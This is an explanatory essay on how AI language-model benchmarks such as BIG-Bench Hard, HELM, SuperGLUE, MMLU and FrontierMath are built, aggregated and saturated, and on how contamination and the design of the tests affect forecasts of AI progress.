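Few developers wanted to run all 204 BIG-bench tasks on every new model, and many used a subset, BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists the filters that produced it. They removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human score, or answers that a program could not easily check. They also removed every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater. Models therefore trailed people by design on all 23 remaining tasks, much as on SuperGLUE.

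This lead disappeared on many of the tasks when the prompt changed. The original results came from models that had to answer immediately. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, who assembled the subset, instead put examples of step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, so that the models wrote out their own reasoning before answering. Google's PaLM then beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. The models had not changed, so the earlier scores partly reflected how researchers asked the questions.

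*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) notes that by early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and reports on the newest models no longer included it. The paper also identifies weaknesses in the tasks. Eight of the 23 have only two possible answers, so random guessing gets about half the questions right. In one task, identifying shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands included exactly three lines.

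Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one that needs similar skills, and revised the new task until two Gemini models both scored below 70% on it. Making problems longer was not always enough. For example, one original task asks whether an expression such as "(not True) or False" is true, and a Gemini model could handle far longer expressions by treating them as a line of code. The new version therefore mixes in statements in ordinary language.

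At launch, the best general-purpose model had an accuracy of 23.9%, and the best model trained to reason at length had 54.2%. The headline scores were lower, at 9.8% and 44.8%, because they use the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores.

### HELM

MMLU and BIG-bench added subjects and tasks, but mostly scored models on whether their answers were right. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, 2022), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, also added other measures. Its core is a grid. The rows are 16 scenarios, such as answering questions about a story, summarizing news or detecting toxic comments. The columns are seven kinds of metric:

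- **Accuracy:** how often the model is right.
- **Calibration:** whether its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.
- **Robustness:** how accurate it remains when the input contains typos and similar changes.
- **Fairness:** how accurate it remains when, for example, the dialect changes.
- **Bias:** whether its output favours some social groups, for instance by mentioning men more often than women.
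- **Toxicity:** how often it produces offensive text.
- **Efficiency:** how much time and computation it needs.

The Stanford team filled 98 of the grid's 112 cells. It ran 30 models with the same prompts and used 26 more scenarios to examine particular skills and risks.

Before HELM, developers and other researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of its core scenarios. The original papers on Google's T5 and on one of Anthropic's models had no datasets in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. This took $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones.

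The models ranked in almost the same order on accuracy, robustness and fairness. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came first on all three, and it was more accurate than the other model in over 90% of head-to-head comparisons. A single model's scores could still differ widely. TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, scored 72.6% on questions about stories but 38.9% when the text was altered to test robustness.

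Models ranked differently on the other metrics. More accurate models tended to be worse calibrated on HellaSwag but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. The model T0++ ranked as the most toxic but among the three least gender-biased, and an early GPT-3 model showed roughly the opposite pattern. Liang and colleagues also note that toxicity was close to zero for nearly every model, so a very small difference could move a model many places in the ranking.

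### Combining the scores

HELM's scenarios use different units, which makes a simple average hard to interpret. HELM therefore ranked models by mean win rate:

mean win rate = average over scenarios of (number of models beaten / number of other models tested)

This works with any units, but a narrow win counts as much as a huge one. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *HELM Lite* that the result also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If only models A and B are compared, and A beats B on two of three scenarios, A's win rate is 67% and B's is 33%. If two more models join that lose to both A and B on those two scenarios but finish between B and A on the third, A still has 67%, but B rises to 78% and takes the lead, although neither model's scores have changed.

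In 2025, a new leaderboard called HELM Capabilities switched to the ordinary average, partly for this reason. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points to a disadvantage of the switch. A developer can raise an average by training hard for a few of the tests, but can raise a win rate only by overtaking other models on many of them.

An average can also hide a serious weakness. *Position* (2026) ranks the same models by a weakest-link score, which penalizes a model for its worst result. On HELM Capabilities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from 5th to 12th because it scored only 0.28 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition math problems. On HELM Lite, a smaller suite from 2023, the top five by average and the top five by weakest link have no model in common. That contrast probably overstates the problem, because HELM Lite scores translation with a measure that gives even good translations low scores.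 A weakest-link ranking may therefore mostly show which models translate well.

### HELM's later leaderboards

HELM Lite had already dropped most of HELM's grid of tasks and metrics. The team cut the robustness and fairness tests because their results had closely followed accuracy, and cut calibration because many developers no longer let outsiders see their models' probabilities. HELM Lite kept only tests of capability and added new ones in law, medicine and translation. The team planned to cover safety in a separate benchmark.

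Later HELM leaderboards covered narrower areas, including medicine, finance, long documents and Arabic. Stanford CRFM produced the Arabic one in December 2025 with the company Arabic.AI, whose own model came first. The leaderboard excluded models that cannot turn off step-by-step reasoning, so it did not rank all leading models. HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers will keep the software and leaderboards available but will not add new evaluations to the leaderboards. HELM had depended on one team to test all models under the same conditions, so its tables will no longer show how new models compare.

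### Can a collection of tasks measure general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no collection of this kind can measure general ability, however large. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. It has rooms such as "The Carrot Room", and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. In their view, adding tasks does not make a benchmark general, just as adding rooms would not make the museum complete.

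Raji and colleagues make two main arguments. First, the makers of GLUE and SuperGLUE chose tasks from what colleagues proposed and what was practical to use, whereas a real test of language understanding would start from a theory of what understanding involves and select tasks to cover it. Second, the data always come from a particular language, place and time. Calling the benchmark "general" hides those limits and encourages companies to make claims that the test cannot support. Raji and colleagues cite Microsoft's "milestone" claim about DeBERTa as an example. They would use benchmarks only for specific, well-defined tasks, and study broader abilities through audits, error analysis and systematically designed test cases.

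Much of this applies to the broader benchmarks too. Students collected MMLU's questions from free online sources, and its law questions are based on US law but aren't labeled that way. BIG-bench consists of whatever tasks its volunteers thought of. HELM's selection is the least arbitrary of the three, because Liang and colleagues began with a list of possible uses and metrics, then chose a subset and stated what was missing, including languages other than English.

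A benchmark does not have to cover every task to be informative. It is useful to the extent that its scores predict performance on the tasks it leaves out. HELM offers some evidence that scores can do this. Text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model on all nine of its core question-answering scenarios, so someone who had seen the results for only eight could have correctly guessed which model would be most accurate on the ninth.

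A model's score on some tasks predicts its performance on others less reliably as the tasks become less alike. Text-davinci-002 and TNLG v2 were the two most accurate models on HELM's core scenarios but among the worst on a test of irregular word forms. The benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of everything people do with language, so there is no statistical basis for extending a score to all of it. Raji and colleagues are therefore right that a high average does not establish general ability. It is still reasonable evidence about tasks similar to those in the benchmark, and a broader benchmark provides such evidence about more tasks.

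## How saturation is measured, and what it tells forecasters

### Scores relative to the human baseline

A chart in the Dynabench paper became a common way to show how quickly benchmarks were falling. Kiela and colleagues rescaled the record scores on popular benchmarks so that each one started at −1 and reached the human baseline at 0. They wrote that models had once needed decades to pass human scores but now routinely did it within a few years. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update, gives the formula:

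position = (score − human baseline) / |starting score − human baseline|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For SuperGLUE, the starting score is 71.5 and the human baseline is 89.8, so one unit on the chart is the 18.3-point gap between them. DeBERTa's ensemble scored 90.3, which is 0.5 points above the human baseline, or 0.5 / 18.3 = +0.03 on the chart. Vega v2 scored 91.3, or +0.08, and a perfect score would be +0.56.

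The size of a unit differs between benchmarks. On MMLU, which started at 48.9 and has an expert estimate of 89.8, one unit is 40.9 points. A 10-point gain moves a model 0.55 units on SuperGLUE but only 0.24 on MMLU, so a steep line may only mean that the initial gap between machines and people was small. The zero line is also only as reliable as the human baseline that sets it.

Both publications call a benchmark saturated once models reach the human baseline, although it may still separate good systems from better ones after that. Contextual AI writes that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE, but by this definition SuperGLUE took longer, about 20 months compared with little more than a year for GLUE.

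### Curves that flatten and curves that jump

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied the shape of record scores over time, without comparing them to human performance. They collected 3,765 language and vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that gathered published results. Only about half had results from three or more dates. From the full collection, they selected the 1,079 score curves with at least five records over at least a year and used an algorithm to group them by shape.

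Of these curves, 460 (43%) rose steadily and 378 (35%) rose early and then flattened. The other 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat for a long time and then jumped.

A flat curve can mean that models have reached the ceiling, that nobody has found a better method, or that researchers have lost interest. The algorithm could not separate these causes. It also required five records, which excluded any benchmark that models solved in two or three big steps, so 35% is not an estimate of the share of benchmarks that saturate.

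Ott and colleagues measure each new record as a share of the benchmark's total improvement:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

This makes different benchmarks comparable, but it hides how much their scores rose. A benchmark that rose from 40% to 45% and another that rose from 40% to 95% are both at 100% of their improvement. The more useful finding for forecasters is that more than a fifth of the curves seemed to have stalled before a late jump.

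### A statistical index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, where models clustered below the ceiling until a new type of model scored higher.

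For each of 60 text benchmarks, the researchers compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. With scores written as fractions and n as the number of test items, the calculation is:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and falls toward 0 as the gap between their scores grows. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

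Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n, rather than by n as in an ordinary standard error, so that test size does not dominate the result. This choice greatly changes the result for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3 came first with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 fifth with 98.2%, a difference of five problems. Since √500 is about 22.4, the formula treats the test as if it had only about 22 problems. SE is then 0.034, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92, which is very high. With the full 500, SE is 0.007, R is 1.4 and S is 0.14, which is low.

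The table repeats the calculation for the five benchmarks that the paper works through. The last two columns use the full test size.

| Benchmark | Test items | Points between first and fifth | S as published | R, full size | S, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 | under 0.001 |
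| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 | under 0.001 |

The paper sorts values of S into five categories, from very low to very high. Using the full size lowers all five benchmarks in the table by at least one category.

By the usual 95% standard, two scores differ reliably when R is above 1.96. LiveBench and MATH-500 fall short of that even at full size, so their top models are hard to separate. MATH-500 still gets a low S because the 0.7 cutoff requires R to be below 0.6, a much tighter cluster than the 95% standard requires. The index labels LiveCodeBench highly saturated, which is doubtful because its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart. One reason to discount test size somewhat is that the ordinary formula ignores noise from different prompts and testing methods,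 but nothing in the paper shows that the square root is the right discount.

SuperGLUE would count as saturated under the published formula. Seven systems scored between the human score of 89.8 and Vega v2's 91.3, so the first- and fifth-ranked systems are at most 1.5 points apart. Pooling the eight test sets, which have fewer than 20,000 items in total, gives an S of at least 0.83.

### What goes with a high index

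Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 with very high saturation. The count includes some benchmarks where progress has stalled below the maximum score, because the index treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest saturation index in the table, though its leaders scored only about 79%. Its organizers regularly update the questions, which limits memorization but does not widen the score gaps between models that are about equally good.

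Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend with age is weak and not statistically significant by itself. The 42.9% figure may be more striking, since it means that many benchmarks lose their ability to rank the top models within two years.

The finding on test size partly results from how S is calculated. If MATH-500 had 5,000 problems and the models' scores stayed the same, S would drop from 0.92 to 0.76. Larger tests do give more precise scores, but that follows from statistics alone.

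The index also depends on up-to-date leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues say BIG-Bench Hard has stayed unsaturated, but leading models had passed 90% on it before their developers stopped using it. When developers stop using a benchmark, its public results can stay spread out because they don't include the newest models.

### Contamination and private tests

Contamination means that test items, or close copies, appear in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues cite several studies of it. One estimated that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been exposed to about 4.7 million benchmark samples. In another, researchers deleted parts of test questions and asked models to fill them in. GPT-4 and Claude did so more accurately than would be expected if they had never seen the questions.

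How much contamination raises a score depends on how much of the test the model has memorized. Suppose a model would get 80% on new questions and has memorized a random quarter of the test. It gets all of that quarter right and 80% of the rest, so it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 85%. The same amount of memorization adds more points for a weak model than for a strong one, but when scores are near the ceiling, a few points can decide the ranking.

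Akhtar and colleagues found no clear difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though keeping the test questions private ought to help. The paper counts eight private benchmarks in one passage and four in another, and either number is too small to rule out a real benefit from privacy. The comparison also covers only how tightly the top scores cluster, so a private test can still give more trustworthy scores than a public one, even if both saturate equally fast.

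Developers can also raise scores without seeing any test items, by training on similar problems or by trying many prompts and keeping whichever works best. Private tests offer less protection against these methods, because the format and subject of the questions soon become known.

Bad test items can hold scores down. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, partly because many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also concluded that scores increasingly reflected whether models had trained on the software projects in the test, which made some items too easy.

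### How well have forecasters done?

SuperGLUE was the subject of two forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. *When will a language model meet or exceed the human baseline* (2020), a question by the user Matthew_Barnett, drew 37 forecasters between August and November 2020. Their combined forecast was 11 March 2021, but the question resolved to 30 December 2020, about ten weeks earlier. Counting from the day forecasting closed, they expected a model to reach the baseline in 130 days, and it took 59.

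In December 2020, Metaculus opened a second question, asking for the best SuperGLUE score as of 14 June 2021. The median forecast from 71 forecasters was 90.46, and the outcome was 90.4. This accuracy is less impressive given that DeBERTa had already reached 90.3 more than a month before the question closed, so a forecast of no change would have been off by only 0.1.

Scores are harder to forecast when a benchmark still has plenty of headroom. In 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict the best scores at the end of June 2022 on MMLU and on MATH, the larger set of problems from which MATH-500 comes. According to his *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022), the best MMLU score was 67.5%, against a forecast of 57.1%, and the best MATH score was 50.3%, against a forecast of 12.7%. The best score in the paper that introduced MATH had been 6.9%, so forecasters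 expected a gain of about 6 points, and the actual gain was about 43.

The miss on MATH resembles the late jumps that Ott and colleagues found. A much larger rise followed on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark run by the research organization Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026, according to the technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. The revision makes the two scores slightly less comparable, but it can hardly explain a rise of more than 90 points.

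Forecasters may also overestimate progress. Another Metaculus question asked for the best score on Humanity's Last Exam before 2026, and the combined forecast of 24 people was 57.3%. In August 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis's version of the exam was still 55.5%, so the forecast was probably too high, although other testing methods may give different scores.

### Does fast saturation mean fast progress?

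*State-of-the-Art*, a scholarly article on benchmarking culture, argues that a rising score on a single scale invites people to extrapolate it. But the time a benchmark lasts depends on where it starts as well as on how fast models improve. In the simplest case,

time to saturation = distance from the best model to the ceiling / speed of progress

where both are measured on some common scale of ability. If a new benchmark lasts half as long as an old one, progress may have doubled, or the designers may have set the new benchmark half as far ahead of current models.

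A benchmark can't rank models if they all score near zero, so designers have good reason not to make one too hard for current models. SuperGLUE's tasks also had to be hard for BERT but manageable for untrained people. Models went from BERT's level to the human level in 20 months, but forecasters can learn less from that than if the tasks had been chosen without considering how BERT or people performed on them.

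How much a score rises when a model improves also depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty. If nearly all of them are equally hard, a small improvement can take the model from failing most to passing most. If they range from easy to extremely hard, the same improvement adds only a few points. A rise from 5% to 97.6% can therefore reflect either a large improvement or, if the questions are similarly hard, a modest one.

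Models keep catching up with the harder tests that designers make. MMLU replaced everyday reading tasks with exam questions, and Humanity's Last Exam used questions by specialists that earlier models had failed. FrontierMath's problems were hard for expert mathematicians, regardless of what any model could do. A high score on them is therefore strong evidence of mathematical skill, even if it is hard to interpret how quickly scores rose. To estimate a rate of progress from a series of benchmarks, a forecaster needs to know how much harder each one is than the last.

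### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI, estimates exactly that. The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, then finds the values that best fit the available scores. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On this S-shaped curve, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

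Models evaluated on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on A, a middle model scores 88% on A and 12% on B, and a new model scores 50% on B. If the old model's capability is set at 0, the middle model's is 2 and the new model's is 4. The old and new models can be compared even though they were never evaluated on the same benchmark. The new model should score 98% on A. Its 2-unit advance over the middle model therefore raises the score by 38 points on B but only 10 on A, because A is nearly saturated.

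When the researchers applied the method to real results, estimated capability rose in a roughly straight line over time. The method used no information about release dates or computing power, so this trend was not built in. Epoch AI puts the rise at about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It now publishes regularly updated estimates as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

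Scores on individual benchmarks can rise very suddenly even when capability follows a straight line on this scale. A benchmark with a slope of 10 goes from 5% to 97.6% as capability rises by about 0.7 units, or a little over a year at the estimated pace. With a slope of 2, the same score gain takes 3.3 units, or more than five years. Fast saturation of a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. A bend in the combined line would be stronger evidence. The 2025 estimate came before the models that saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, so it cannot show whether the pace changed in 2026.

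The combined scale has weaknesses of its own:

- **Its units have no independent meaning.** The straight line depends partly on the choice of an S-shaped curve. Nothing guarantees that one more unit has the same practical value at the top of the scale as at the bottom.
- **It reduces ability to one number.** Two models can have the same capability although one is better at mathematics and the other at writing.
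- **It inherits errors in the scores.** Contamination and heavy optimization raise the estimates, and Epoch AI says that the field still needs better ways to make scores from different sources comparable.
- **It is least precise near the ceiling.** With a slope of 1, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units, but going from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7. A few wrong answers in the key can then shift a model a long way.

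Epoch AI's test for detecting acceleration also simplifies by assuming that progress changes speed at a single moment, while a real acceleration might be gradual. The method needs a steady supply of new benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, because if a model scores near 100% on every benchmark, its ability could be slightly or far above what the hardest one can measure.
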